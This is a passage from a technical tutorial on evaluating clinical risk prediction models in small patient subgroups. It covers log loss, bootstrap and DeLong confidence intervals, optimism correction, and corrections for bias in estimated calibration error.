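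The baseline for each subgroup's skill score also has to be that subgroup's own incidence. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) cites a warning by the meteorologists Hamill and Juras that pooling places with different climates can make forecasts look more skillful than they are. Pooling patients can do the same. If we pool the two Stanford age groups, a model that predicts only each group's death rate has a skill score of about 0.07 against the pooled rate, even though its score is 0 within each group.

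Van Calster and colleagues class skill scores as strictly proper, while *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) states that the usual ratio is not a proper score. Dividing the loss by a baseline fixed in advance cannot change which prediction is best, but evaluators usually compute the baseline from the same outcomes as the loss, so it also varies by chance. This matters little in a large subgroup, but the ratio is unstable in a small one with two or three deaths. In a subgroup with no deaths, the baseline entropy is zero, so the skill score is undefined.

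### Comparing two models on the same patients

Comparing two models within one subgroup avoids the incidence problem. Both losses contain the same entropy, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving only the difference in calibration and sharpness. Pfohl and colleagues mainly made this kind of comparison, measuring each alternative training method against the standard one on the same patients.

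Comparing two models' log loss among Black patients can show that the new model is better than the old one for them, but not that it works as well for them as for white patients. The size of the improvement is also hard to compare across subgroups, because there is less loss to remove where the outcome is rare. In a small subgroup, the worse model can have the lower loss by chance.

### When to report log loss

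Log loss is most useful for choosing between models or versions of a model. It gives a single number for comparing them when one ranks patients better and the other is better calibrated. It can also detect errors that ACE misses, such as predicting 50% for everyone when half the patients have a true risk of 10% and the other half have a true risk of 90%.

AUC and a calibration measure are more informative than log loss for describing a model's performance in each subgroup, because a high loss does not by itself show what is wrong. Van Calster and colleagues leave log loss and the Brier score out of their essential measures, as does the journal version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Evaluators who report log loss by subgroup should also report the incidence and entropy, or at least the skill score.

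Neither log loss nor the Brier score measures whether a model leads to good decisions. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compared two miscalibrated models of a disease with a prevalence of 20%, both with an AUC of 0.75. The model that underestimated risk had a better Brier score (0.154) than the one that overestimated it (0.171). Log loss also ranks the model that underestimates first. But if the disease is deadly and the treatment is harmless, doctors should prefer the model that overestimates. Net benefit, which counts correctly treated patients and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary treatment, favored that model. At a treatment threshold of 5%, it was 0.158 for the model that overestimated risk and 0.148 for the other.

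## Percentile bootstrap confidence intervals

In *Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality*, Patel, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts death within a year for adults with mild-to-moderate kidney disease. Its AUC was 0.875 overall, 0.724 for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and 0.971 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. At face value, the model ranks patients rather poorly in the first group and almost perfectly in the second. The paper gives a confidence interval for the overall AUC (0.868 to 0.883) but none for the subgroups.

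Both groups were small, with 2,974 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and 1,573 American Indian or Alaska Native patients in a cohort of 375,495. Patel and colleagues held out a fifth of their data for testing, which would be about 595 and 315 people from these groups. If they died at the same rate as the whole cohort, 6.5% over the study, the test set would include about 39 and 20 deaths. The real numbers are probably lower, because the model's mean squared error in each group was about half the overall value, and for a rare outcome this error mostly reflects the incidence.

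We can estimate the missing 95% intervals with a textbook formula for the standard error of an AUC. The interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.82 for the AUC of 0.724, which is based on 39 deaths, and from about 0.92 to 1.02 for the AUC of 0.971, which is based on 20 deaths, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. The model may really be worse at ranking Pacific Islander patients, but we can't tell from these data whether the problem is slight or severe. For worsening heart failure, the study's other outcome, the same group had the highest AUC of any racial or ethnic group (0.946).

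Patel and colleagues did not plot calibration curves for each subgroup because some groups had too few events for a stable curve. They used single-number measures instead, which are usually steadier than a curve but still need intervals when there are so few events.

### How to compute the interval

Evaluators usually have only one test set, so the bootstrap draws artificial ones from it. For a subgroup of n patients, the percentile bootstrap has four steps:

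1. Draw n patients at random from the subgroup with replacement, so that a patient can appear several times or not at all.
2. Compute the metric on this resample, using each patient's original predicted risk and outcome.
3. Repeat the first two steps 1,000 to 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as the ends of the 95% interval. With 1,000 results, these are roughly the 25th and 975th values.

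The five-patient subgroup from the AUC example also illustrates resampling. The two patients with events had predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.12, the three without events had risks of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.05, and the AUC was 0.83.

| Events in the resample | Non-events in the resample | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.12 | 0.20, 0.08, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.30, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.08, 0.05 | 1.00 |
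| None | 0.20, 0.08, 0.08, 0.05, 0.05 | Undefined |

The evaluator can resample within each subgroup, as here, or resample the whole test set and pick out the subgroup each time. The second method lets the subgroup's size vary, which makes little difference unless the subgroup is very small.

A thousand resamples are usually enough. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty*, compared bootstrap methods in a large simulation and found that their conclusions would have been the same with 100 resamples as with 1,000, although 10 gave noticeably worse results. Using more resamples makes the interval's endpoints depend less on the random draws, but it does not make up for having too few patients, because every resample is drawn from the same patients.

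### Drawing patients, not visits

The bootstrap assumes that the units it draws are independent. Two visits by the same patient are not independent, because a model that underestimates someone's risk in March will probably do so again in June. If the test set has several records per patient, the evaluator should use the cluster bootstrap, which draws patients and keeps all the records of each patient drawn.

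Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives a formula for how much the repetition matters. Suppose each person contributes m records, and ρ is the correlation between the model's performance on two records from the same person. The variance of the estimated performance is then about

1 + ρ(m − 1)

times what it would be with the same number of independent records. If ρ is 0.1 and each patient has three records, the correct interval is about 10% wider than one that treats the records as independent. With 30 records per patient, it is about twice as wide.

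Even cluster bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when there are few people. Anglin simulated tests of text classifiers, with several texts by each author. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, intervals from one version of the cluster bootstrap covered the true value 91.7% of the time. Coverage was 94.7% with the hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples authors and then resamples texts within each author. A hospital test set has far more than 20 patients, but a small subgroup within it may not.

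In the kidney-disease study, each person could contribute a record for every year of follow-up. Patel and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples but did not say whether they resampled people or yearly records. If they resampled records, their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. The Stanford evaluation avoided this problem by keeping one admission per patient.

### Resamples without events

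AUC is undefined in a resample that has no events. If a subgroup of n patients has k events, the probability of such a resample is

(1 − k/n)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−k</sup>

The chance that a resample contains no events is 37% when the subgroup has one event, 5% with three, 0.7% with five and about 1 in 22,000 with ten. In her simulations, Anglin dropped resamples without events. An evaluator who does the same should report how many were dropped, because more than a handful means the subgroup has too few events for a useful interval.

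A worse problem is that the deaths in the remaining resamples are all drawn from the same few patients. We would expect about three deaths among American Indian or Alaska Native patients in the Stanford test set. If all three of those patients had higher predicted risks than every survivor, the AUC would be 1 in every usable resample and the interval would run from 1 to 1, even though a fourth patient who died could have had a much lower predicted risk.

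### Stratified resampling

Stratified resampling avoids resamples without events by drawing events and non-events separately, keeping the number of each the same as in the original data. It suits AUC, which does not depend directly on the incidence. With 40 events, ordinary and stratified resampling give AUC intervals that differ in width by about 1%. With five events, the ordinary interval is more than 10% wider, because some of its resamples have only one or two events.

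Calibration error and log loss do depend on how common the outcome is, and stratified resampling removes part of their variation. Suppose a subgroup has 2,000 patients, 40 of whom died, and the model gave each of them a 2% risk of death. The number of deaths varies between ordinary resamples with a standard deviation of about 6, but it is 40 in every stratified one. The 95% intervals are approximately as follows:

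| | Ordinary resampling | Stratified resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the resample | 28 to 52 | 40 to 40 |
| Observed ÷ expected deaths | 0.70 to 1.30 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Log loss | 0.075 to 0.121 | 0.098 to 0.098 |

The stratified intervals in the last two rows have zero width, as if the hospital knew the model's calibration exactly, even though another 2,000 patients from the same population could easily include 30 deaths or 50. A real model predicts different risks for different patients, so its stratified intervals would have some width, but they would still be too narrow.

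Evaluators should therefore use ordinary resampling for calibration and loss, and can use either method for AUC. The exception is a study that fixed the number of events in advance, for example by choosing ten patients without the disease for each patient with it, where stratified resampling matches how the researchers collected the data. But the incidence in such a study is artificial, so its calibration results may not apply to ordinary patients.

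### DeLong intervals

For AUC, evaluators can use a formula instead of resampling. The most common is DeLong's. For each event, the evaluator computes the share of non-events that have a lower predicted risk. For each non-event, they compute the share of events that have a higher one. If there are n<sub>1</sub> events and n<sub>0</sub> non-events, the standard error (SE) of the AUC satisfies

SE² = (variance of the events' shares)/n<sub>1</sub> + (variance of the non-events' shares)/n<sub>0</sub>

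The 95% interval is the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When events are rare, the first term is usually much larger than the second, so adding survivors to a subgroup improves precision very little.

In the five-patient example, the shares are 1 and 2/3 for the events, and 1/2, 1 and 1 for the non-events. Each term comes to 0.028, so the standard error is 0.24 and the interval runs from 0.37 to 1.30. The upper end is impossible because the formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, while an AUC near 1 has much more room to fall than to rise. (Computing the interval for the log odds of the AUC and converting it back keeps both ends between 0 and 1.)

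DeLong's method is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it applies only to AUC. An evaluator who also reports calibration and log loss needs the bootstrap for those. DeLong's method also assumes independent patients, unless the evaluator uses a version adapted to repeated records.

### Basic and BCa intervals

Two other bootstrap intervals use the same resamples as the percentile method but read them differently. The basic bootstrap reflects the percentile interval around the original estimate. If q<sub>low</sub> and q<sub>high</sub> are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, the basic interval runs from

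2 × estimate − q<sub>high</sub> to 2 × estimate − q<sub>low</sub>

The basic bootstrap interval is based on the assumption that resampled values differ from the estimate in the same way as the estimate differs from the population value. If resamples tend to fall below the estimate, the estimate probably falls below the population value, so the interval should extend further upward. For an AUC of 0.90 with a percentile interval from 0.78 to 0.97, the basic interval runs from 0.83 to 1.02. Reflecting the percentile interval around the estimate makes the upper side the longer one and puts the upper limit above 1, the maximum possible AUC.

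The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap keeps the resampled values as they are but chooses different quantiles. It uses two corrections:

- The bias correction, z<sub>0</sub>, depends on the share of resampled values at or below the original estimate. It is zero if the share is half.
- The acceleration, a, measures skewness. To compute it, the evaluator leaves out one patient at a time and recalculates the metric.

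With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the lower end of the interval is the quantile at

Φ(z<sub>0</sub> + (z<sub>0</sub> − 1.96)/(1 − a(z<sub>0</sub> − 1.96)))

and the upper end uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. If both corrections are zero, this gives the usual 2.5% and 97.5%. If 54% of the resampled values are at or below the estimate and the acceleration is zero, BCa uses the 3.9% and 98.5% quantiles, which moves the interval up slightly.

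### How often the intervals contain the true value

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared these three bootstrap intervals on medical images. The part of the study most relevant to risk models used 19 trained models for each of 12 classification tasks, giving 228 combinations. The tasks included sorting retinal photographs, CT scans and pictures of skin lesions into two to six classes.

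For each combination, the researchers fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs and treated it as the population. They then measured coverage on 10,000 simulated test sets at each size from 10 to 250 images, and on fewer at some larger sizes.

The percentile bootstrap was the most reliable across metrics and sample sizes. BCa had better coverage for AUC in small samples, but it failed badly for medians, where its coverage worsened as the sample grew. BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library, so people may use it without choosing it. The basic bootstrap usually had the worst coverage of the three. André and colleagues did not test DeLong's method.

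For AUC, the typical coverage of the percentile interval reached 92.5% at about 25 images, which many evaluators would accept. But the intervals were very wide in small samples, and even with 1,000 images the typical width was above 0.05. An interval can therefore have nearly the right coverage at sample sizes where it is too wide to be useful.

The figure of 25 does not apply to most clinical subgroups. It is the total number of images in a test set, including those without the condition, and a subgroup of 25 patients with a 2% incidence will usually have no events. André and colleagues also found that the failures were concentrated in tasks where some classes were rare. With 50 images, these tasks accounted for all the cases of unusually poor coverage for accuracy and 18 of 23 for balanced accuracy, the average share of correct classifications across classes. Hospital mortality data are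 usually far more unbalanced than the data in these tasks.

For a rare outcome, planning the sample size around the number of events makes more sense. By the same textbook formula as before, an interval 0.05 wide around an AUC of 0.80 requires about 440 events, or about 22,000 patients at an incidence of 2%.

The simulation by Zrimšek and Štrumbelj supports part of this ranking. They tested intervals for means, medians, standard deviations, correlations and extreme percentiles, with sample sizes from 4 to 256. By a fairly lenient standard, the 90% and 95% intervals had unacceptable coverage in 82% of the settings for the basic bootstrap and in 48% each for the percentile and BCa methods. Most of these failures occurred in samples of 32 or fewer.

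The double bootstrap performed best overall but failed in 33% of the settings. It resamples each resample to estimate how far off the percentile interval is, then adjusts the quantiles to compensate. With 1,000 resamples at each level, this takes a million calculations instead of a thousand. The study did not include AUC or proportions, so its results don't show how much the double bootstrap would improve an AUC interval in a small subgroup.

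Zrimšek and Štrumbelj also warn that an interval can have the right overall coverage even if each end misses the true value at the wrong rate. A 95% interval should be entirely above the true value 2.5% of the time and entirely below it 2.5% of the time. If an AUC interval were entirely above it 4.5% of the time and entirely below it 0.5% of the time, coverage would still be 95%, but the lower end would too often make the model look better than it is. The lower end matters most when checking whether a model might be unacceptably poor for a subgroup.

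### Metrics close to 0 or 1

The percentile bootstrap works badly for proportions near 0 or 1. Suppose a model's true sensitivity, the share of events it places above a chosen threshold, is 95%, and the subgroup has 20 events. The model has a 36% chance of catching all 20. If it does, every resample also has a sensitivity of 100%, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true value. The coverage of this nominal 95% interval therefore cannot exceed 64%.

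In Anglin's simulations, with a true proportion of 0.95 and samples of 10 to 250, the coverage of percentile bootstrap intervals rarely reached 95% and dropped sharply at some sample sizes. BCa intervals had better coverage, but not in small samples.

She corrects for this by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. In the example, the evaluator would resample from 21 successes and one failure, giving an interval of about 86% to 100%. This correction kept coverage at or above 95% in every setting she presents for simple proportions.

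An evaluator can also use a formula, such as the Wilson interval, for a subgroup's sensitivity or incidence. The Wilson interval also pulls the estimate toward one half, and it had good coverage in the same simulations. For 30 events and a sensitivity of 88%, it runs from 72% to 96%, while the simplest textbook interval runs from 76% to nearly 100%. If none of a subgroup's 100 patients died, the bootstrap interval for incidence would be 0% to 0%, and the Wilson interval would be 0% to 3.7%.

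AUC is not a simple proportion, because its pairs share patients, and Anglin did not test it. But it has the same weakness when the ranking is perfect or nearly so. An AUC of 0.971 from a small group, as in the kidney-disease study, is therefore a result for which a percentile interval may be too narrow. (Calibration error has a different problem near its limit of zero, because resampling adds noise that pushes it upward.)

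### What the interval leaves out

Like any confidence interval, a bootstrap interval accounts only for the chance selection of patients into the test set, and other sources of error can be larger.

The calculation keeps the model fixed, so the interval omits variation from training. Retraining the model on other patients from the same hospital might change its AUC considerably in a small subgroup, since few of the training patients would belong to that subgroup. A hospital that has already chosen a model does not need to include this variation, but researchers who want to know whether a training method works well for a subgroup have to repeat the training to capture it.

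The interval also doesn't apply to other hospitals. The patients in the kidney-disease study all belonged to one health system, and resampling them can't show how the model would perform where doctors order different tests or treat different people. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs testing elsewhere.

Resampling also repeats any errors in the recorded outcomes. Patel and colleagues used a computer program to find episodes of worsening heart failure in medical records, and they report that its accuracy was above 90% to 95% in earlier checks. Even a small error rate matters when the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients have an episode, and a program finds all of them but also flags 1% of the remaining patients, about a third of the recorded events will be false. If the program makes more mistakes with one group's records than another's, it can create or hide a gap between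 the groups.

### Testing a model on its own training data

The interval also does not correct for optimism, the overestimate of performance that comes from testing a model on its own training data. Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020) point out in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* that many medical articles correct the AUC for optimism but report an uncorrected DeLong interval with it. That interval is centered on the uncorrected AUC, so its coverage can be far below 95%.

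A held-out test set avoids the problem. But researchers with little data often prefer to use every patient for training, and small subgroups make this especially tempting. They can then estimate the optimism with Harrell's correction:

1. Fit the model to all the patients and compute its AUC on the same patients.
2. Draw a bootstrap resample and fit a new model to it.
3. Compute the new model's AUC on the resample and on the original patients. The difference is an estimate of the optimism.
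4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the AUC in step 1.

Suppose the original AUC is 0.82, and the new models have an average AUC of 0.84 on their own resamples and 0.80 on the original patients. The optimism is 0.04, so the corrected AUC is 0.78.

Noma and colleagues propose two intervals for the corrected value. The simpler one takes the percentile interval of the new models' AUCs on their own resamples and subtracts the optimism from both ends. In the example, an interval of 0.78 to 0.86 would become 0.74 to 0.82. The other repeats the entire correction within each resample, which requires fitting four million models if there are 2,000 resamples at each level.

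In *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) argue that both intervals reflect how average performance would vary if researchers repeated the whole process of developing a model. They argue that most readers, such as hospitals, instead want to know how well the model they have will perform on new patients.

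The difference is clearest for calibration. An ordinary logistic regression always has a calibration slope of exactly 1 on the data used to fit it. Each model refitted to a resample therefore has a slope of 1 on that resample, so the simpler interval has no width. The interval that takes more computation has some width, but Takano and colleagues found that its coverage for calibration was much too low, even in larger samples.

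They recommend methods aimed at the final model. The one that takes less computation needs only a small change to Harrell's correction. In step 4, the researcher subtracts each difference separately from the original AUC instead of averaging the differences, then takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results. In simulations, this came close to a more computationally intensive reference method when there were enough events for each variable in the model, but its intervals could be too narrow when there were few. A small subgroup analyzed on its own would often have few events per variable.

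### An interval that is too narrow

Published intervals can also be wrong because of how researchers computed them. *Early detection of heart failure using in-patient longitudinal electronic health records* (Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues, 2024) tested a neural network that predicts a first hospital stay for heart failure three years ahead. It reports an AUC of 0.861 for the 4,510 men in the test set, with a 95% interval from 0.859 to 0.861.

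A rough rule shows that this cannot be right. For a fairly rare outcome and an AUC between about 0.7 and 0.9, the interval extends about 0.5/√k on each side, where k is the number of events. The rule gives 0.01 for the heart-attack model described earlier, which had 2,716 deaths, and 0.08 for the youngest Stanford patients, who had about 43 events. Both values match the published intervals.

The full test set for the heart-failure model had 945 events among 8,977 people. If men had events at the same rate, about 475 of those events were in men, and the interval for men should run from about 0.84 to 0.88. The published interval is about a twentieth as wide. An interval that narrow would require roughly 200,000 men with heart failure.

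Drozdov and colleagues write only that the AUC intervals were "calculated empirically using 2,000 bootstrap samples". The standard deviation of the 2,000 resampled AUCs should be about 0.011, and it directly estimates the uncertainty in the AUC. Mistakenly dividing it by √2,000, as if the aim were to estimate the average of the resampled values, would give an interval about 0.001 wide, which is roughly the width reported. Such an interval would keep shrinking as the computer drew more resamples, even with no new data. The article doesn't give enough detail to confirm that this happened.

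Other results in the same table have similar faults. The AUC for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other" is 0.874, but its interval runs from 0.869 to 0.873, which excludes the estimate. For White patients, the lower limit of the interval is above the upper limit. Men are only half of the patients in the test set, so their interval for sensitivity should be wider than the one for the whole set, but it is narrower (35% to 38%, compared with 33% to 40%).

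The consequences are most serious for the smallest groups. The test set had 113 Black patients, for whom the article reports a sensitivity of 18% with an interval from 16% to 21%. At the overall event rate, about 12 of them would have had heart failure. Detecting two cases out of 11 would give a sensitivity of 18%, and the exact 95% interval for that proportion runs from 2% to 52%.

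## Why calibration error is overestimated in small subgroups

As the comparison of smoothers showed, even a perfectly calibrated model has an estimated ACE above zero, and the excess tends to be largest in small subgroups. So a model that is equally well calibrated for everyone will usually look worse calibrated for minority groups. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call the cause of this excess folding bias.

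### How noise turns into error

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% risk for some patients. By chance, the observed rate might be 12% in one test set and 8% in another. These errors of +2 and −2 percentage points average to zero, but their absolute values average to 2 points because taking absolute values prevents chance errors from cancelling out.

Taking absolute values adds little bias where the model is badly wrong. If the model underestimates a risk by 10 percentage points and the estimated calibration curve is rarely off by more than 4, the estimated error will have the same sign in nearly every test set, so its absolute value will average about 10 points.

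The size of the bias follows from a standard formula. Let e be the true error at some predicted risk, and suppose the estimated error follows a normal distribution around e with standard error σ. Its absolute value then has a folded normal distribution, with the mean

μ(e, σ) = σ√(2/π) exp(−e²/(2σ²)) + e[2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. If the model is perfectly calibrated, e is zero and the mean is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. This is the noise floor, the average ACE that a perfect model would show.

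The table shows the formula's results for a subgroup with a standard error of 0.020 at every predicted risk, and for a subgroup with ten times as many patients, which reduces the standard error to about 0.0063.

| True error at every predicted risk | Expected ACE, smaller subgroup | Expected ACE, larger subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
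| 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

A perfectly calibrated model appears to be off by 1.6 percentage points in the smaller subgroup and by 0.5 in the larger. If the true error is 1 point in both, the expected ACE is about 74% higher in the smaller subgroup, but this difference disappears when the true error is 4 points. Averaging over the patients in a subgroup does not remove the bias, because the estimated absolute error is too high on average at each patient's predicted risk.

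### What sets the floor

An evaluator can estimate the noise floor by averaging the standard errors of the fitted curve over the patients and multiplying by 0.80. For planning, a rough formula is enough. If a curve has d parameters and the subgroup has n patients and an incidence of r, the floor is about

0.80 × √(d × r(1 − r)/n)

Flexible smoothers have no fixed number of parameters, but software usually reports an effective number. With two parameters, 500 patients and an incidence of 7%, the formula gives 0.013. Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculated 0.012 for a similar real test set.

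The floor depends on the incidence as well as the number of patients. For a subgroup of 1,000 patients, it would be about 0.005 at an incidence of 2% and 0.011 at 10%. A perfect model would therefore seem about twice as badly calibrated in the subgroup with the higher incidence. Relative to the incidence, however, the noise is worse in the 2% subgroup, where the floor is a quarter of the average risk.

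### One model tested on 500 to 32,000 patients

Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured the bias in real data from GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart-attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They set aside 32,000 patients for testing and fitted two logistic regressions with the same seven inputs, one to the remaining 8,830 patients and one to 500 of them. They kept both models fixed and computed the ICI, the version of ACE that uses a flexible smoother, on random test samples of four sizes. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

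| Patients in test sample | ICI, model trained on 8,830 | ICI, model trained on 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0194 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0170 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0164 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0159 |

The models are the same in every row, so any trend down a column is bias. For the better model, the ICI is three times as high with 500 patients as with 32,000. If those samples had been a minority group and a majority group, an evaluator would probably have reported that the model was much less reliable for the minority. The worse model's ICI falls by only 18% over the same range, because most of its measured error is real miscalibration.

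This overestimate can mislead a fairness evaluation. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to recognize malignant skin lesions in photographs from Brazil. The dataset had about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin. The network's AUC did not differ significantly between the two groups, but several calibration measures were significantly worse for dark skin. When the researchers reduced the light-skin test set to the size of the dark-skin one, the calibration differences disappeared.

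This result alone does not prove that the original gap was spurious, since a smaller sample also makes a real difference harder to detect. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which they knew the true probabilities. For a perfectly calibrated model, the binned calibration error was significantly higher on 10% of the test set than on all of it. The effect shrank as they made the model's calibration worse. They point out that developers now often recalibrate models after training, which brings the true error close to zero, where the bias is largest.

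A simple check is to match subgroup sizes by drawing a random sample from the larger subgroup. This gives both subgroups a similar bias if their incidences are also similar, but it does not remove the bias, and it discards most of the larger subgroup's data. Averaging the results over many random draws recovers some of the lost precision.

### Plug-in and inversion corrections

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose four corrections that use all the data. Each needs only each patient's estimated error, ê = ĉ(p) − p, and the standard error of the calibration curve at that patient's predicted risk, which standard smoothing software provides.

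The plug-in method treats the estimated error as if it were the true one:

1. For each patient, use the folded normal formula to calculate the average absolute error that repeated studies would find if ê were the true error.
2. Subtract |ê| from this average. The difference is the estimated bias.
3. Subtract the estimated bias from |ê|.
4. Average the results over the patients.

Step 3 gives a negative number whenever |ê| is less than about 0.44 standard errors. The local plug-in method replaces each negative number with zero before averaging. The global plug-in method averages first and replaces the average with zero only if it is negative.

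Plug-in corrections tend to be too small where the model is well calibrated. The bias is largest when the true error is zero, but the correction uses the estimated error, which is usually away from zero, so the formula gives a smaller bias.

The inversion method finds the true error that would produce the estimated error on average. If the estimated error and the standard error are both 0.020, the method gives 0.0145, because μ(0.0145, 0.020) is 0.020. If the estimated error is below the noise floor, no true error could produce it on average, so the method sets the error to zero.

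Local inversion does this separately for each patient. Global inversion assumes instead that the true error curve has the same shape as the estimated one but is smaller by a constant factor k:

1. Multiply every patient's estimated error by k, a number between 0 and 1.
2. Use the formula to calculate the ACE that these smaller errors would produce on average.
3. Adjust k until this matches the ACE actually observed. If the observed ACE is at or below the noise floor, set k to zero.
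4. Multiply the observed ACE by k.

We can compare the methods on a hypothetical subgroup in which half the patients have an estimated error of 0.005 and the other half have 0.030. The standard error is 0.020 for every patient, which gives a noise floor of 0.016.

| | Patients at 0.005 | Patients at 0.030 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.0175 |
| Local plug-in | 0 | 0.029 | 0.0144 |
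| Local inversion | 0 | 0.029 | 0.0143 |
| Global plug-in | −0.006 | 0.029 | 0.0112 |
| Global inversion | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.0073 |

Global inversion makes by far the largest correction. The uncorrected ACE is barely above the floor, so the method treats most of the apparent error as noise and shrinks all of it by the same factor. This is sensible if the model is close to calibrated everywhere. But if the model is accurate for the first half of the patients and wrong by 3 points for the second half, global inversion removes more than half of that real error.

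### What the corrections cost

The simulations by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, used earlier to compare smoothers, also tested the corrections. The model was exactly right in some simulations, while in the others the researchers fitted a model to 1,000 patients and usually left out a term that affected the outcome. The total error in the table is the average distance between the estimated and true ICI, so it reflects both bias and random variation.

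| | Average estimate when the true ICI was 0 (LOESS) | Same, with a GAM | Total error for miscalibrated models (LOESS) | Same, with a GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0245 | 0.0184 | 0.0127 | 0.0109 |
| Local plug-in | 0.0180 | 0.0140 | 0.0112 | 0.0107 |
| Local inversion | 0.0149 | 0.0118 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 |
| Global plug-in | 0.0139 | 0.0121 | 0.0112 | 0.0110 |
| Global inversion | 0.0083 | 0.0089 | 0.0124 | 0.0120 |

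For a perfectly calibrated model, global inversion removed 66% of the bias with LOESS and 52% with a GAM. Some bias remained because a corrected ICI cannot be negative, so overestimates in some samples have no underestimates to offset them. For miscalibrated models, global inversion sometimes overcorrected, and with a GAM its total error was 10% higher than with no correction. The other methods removed less bias for the calibrated model but had lower total error for the miscalibrated ones.

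The GUSTO-I results follow the same pattern. With 500 patients, global inversion lowered the better model's ICI from 0.0130 to 0.0067, which was closer than any other method's estimate to the value of about 0.004 in the largest sample. For the worse model, global inversion gave 0.0144 with 500 patients, which is too low, since every method gave 0.0158 with 32,000. Local inversion also gave 0.0158 with 500 patients.

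Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend global inversion. This is a reasonable choice for comparing subgroups, because a bias that differs between groups can create a gap, while extra random variation mostly makes the comparison less precise. But global inversion doesn't remove all of the bias. The better model's corrected ICI was still 1.7 times as high with 500 patients as with 32,000. Evaluators should also report the uncorrected value and the noise floor, so readers can see how much of the estimate the correction removed.

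Global inversion also reduces E90, the 90th percentile of patients' absolute errors, more than the other methods do. For perfectly calibrated models with LOESS curves, it lowered the average E90 from 0.046 to 0.015, while no other method brought it below 0.041.

None of the corrections can fix a poorly fitted calibration curve. If the smoother is too stiff to follow a real bend, the estimated error is already too small, and a correction will make it smaller still. The corrections also depend on accurate standard errors and a normal approximation, which is doubtful in a subgroup with five or ten events.

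### Binned and squared errors

Machine learning researchers noticed the problem earlier in binned calibration error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, using test sets of 200 cases and computing the error with 15 bins. The binned error was consistently well above zero. They found the bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models, and was smaller when bins had equal numbers of cases than when they had equal width.

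Binning can also make the error look too small, as in the earlier example with a single wide bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that with unlimited data, the binned error cannot exceed the true error. For one image-recognition model, the estimated error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method adds equal-sized bins until the observed event rate falls from one bin to the next, which they take as a sign of noise. It worked better than an older correction when models were miscalibrated, but worse when they were perfectly calibrated.

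That older correction comes from meteorology and applies to squared error, where the bias is much easier to remove. If an estimated error ê has a true value e and a standard error σ, then on average

ê² = e² + σ²

The bias of a squared error is σ² whatever the true error e is, so the evaluator can estimate and subtract it. The bias of an absolute error depends on e, which is unknown. Kumar and colleagues suggested estimating this bias by simulation for binned errors, and the plug-in method extends their idea to smooth curves.

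Squared error still needs the correction. Its bias is inversely proportional to the number of patients. At the same incidence, the bias is ten times as large in a subgroup one-tenth the size. This matters for the squared version of ACE in Pfohl and colleagues' 2020 evaluation, where the largest racial or ethnic group was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

### An estimate that errs on the low side

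Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid folding by using the fitted curve only to decide the direction of the error. For a yes-or-no outcome, their method works as follows:

1. Divide the patients into five parts and fit a calibration curve to four of them.
2. For each patient in the fifth part, check whether the curve lies above or below the predicted risk p.
3. If it lies above, record Y − p, where Y is again the patient's outcome. If it lies below, record p − Y.
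4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average all the recorded values.

The recorded values average out to the true absolute error when the curve has the direction of the error right, and to minus that amount when it has the direction wrong. Mistakes about direction can therefore only lower the expected result, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 prediction models, using artificial outcomes for which they knew the true error. Most methods that fit a curve and measured the error on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of the datasets. Versions of the new method overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and the new method's typical estimate was 84% of the true error. They also proved that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting, so an evaluator has to choose between a method that tends to overestimate the error and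 one that tends to underestimate it.

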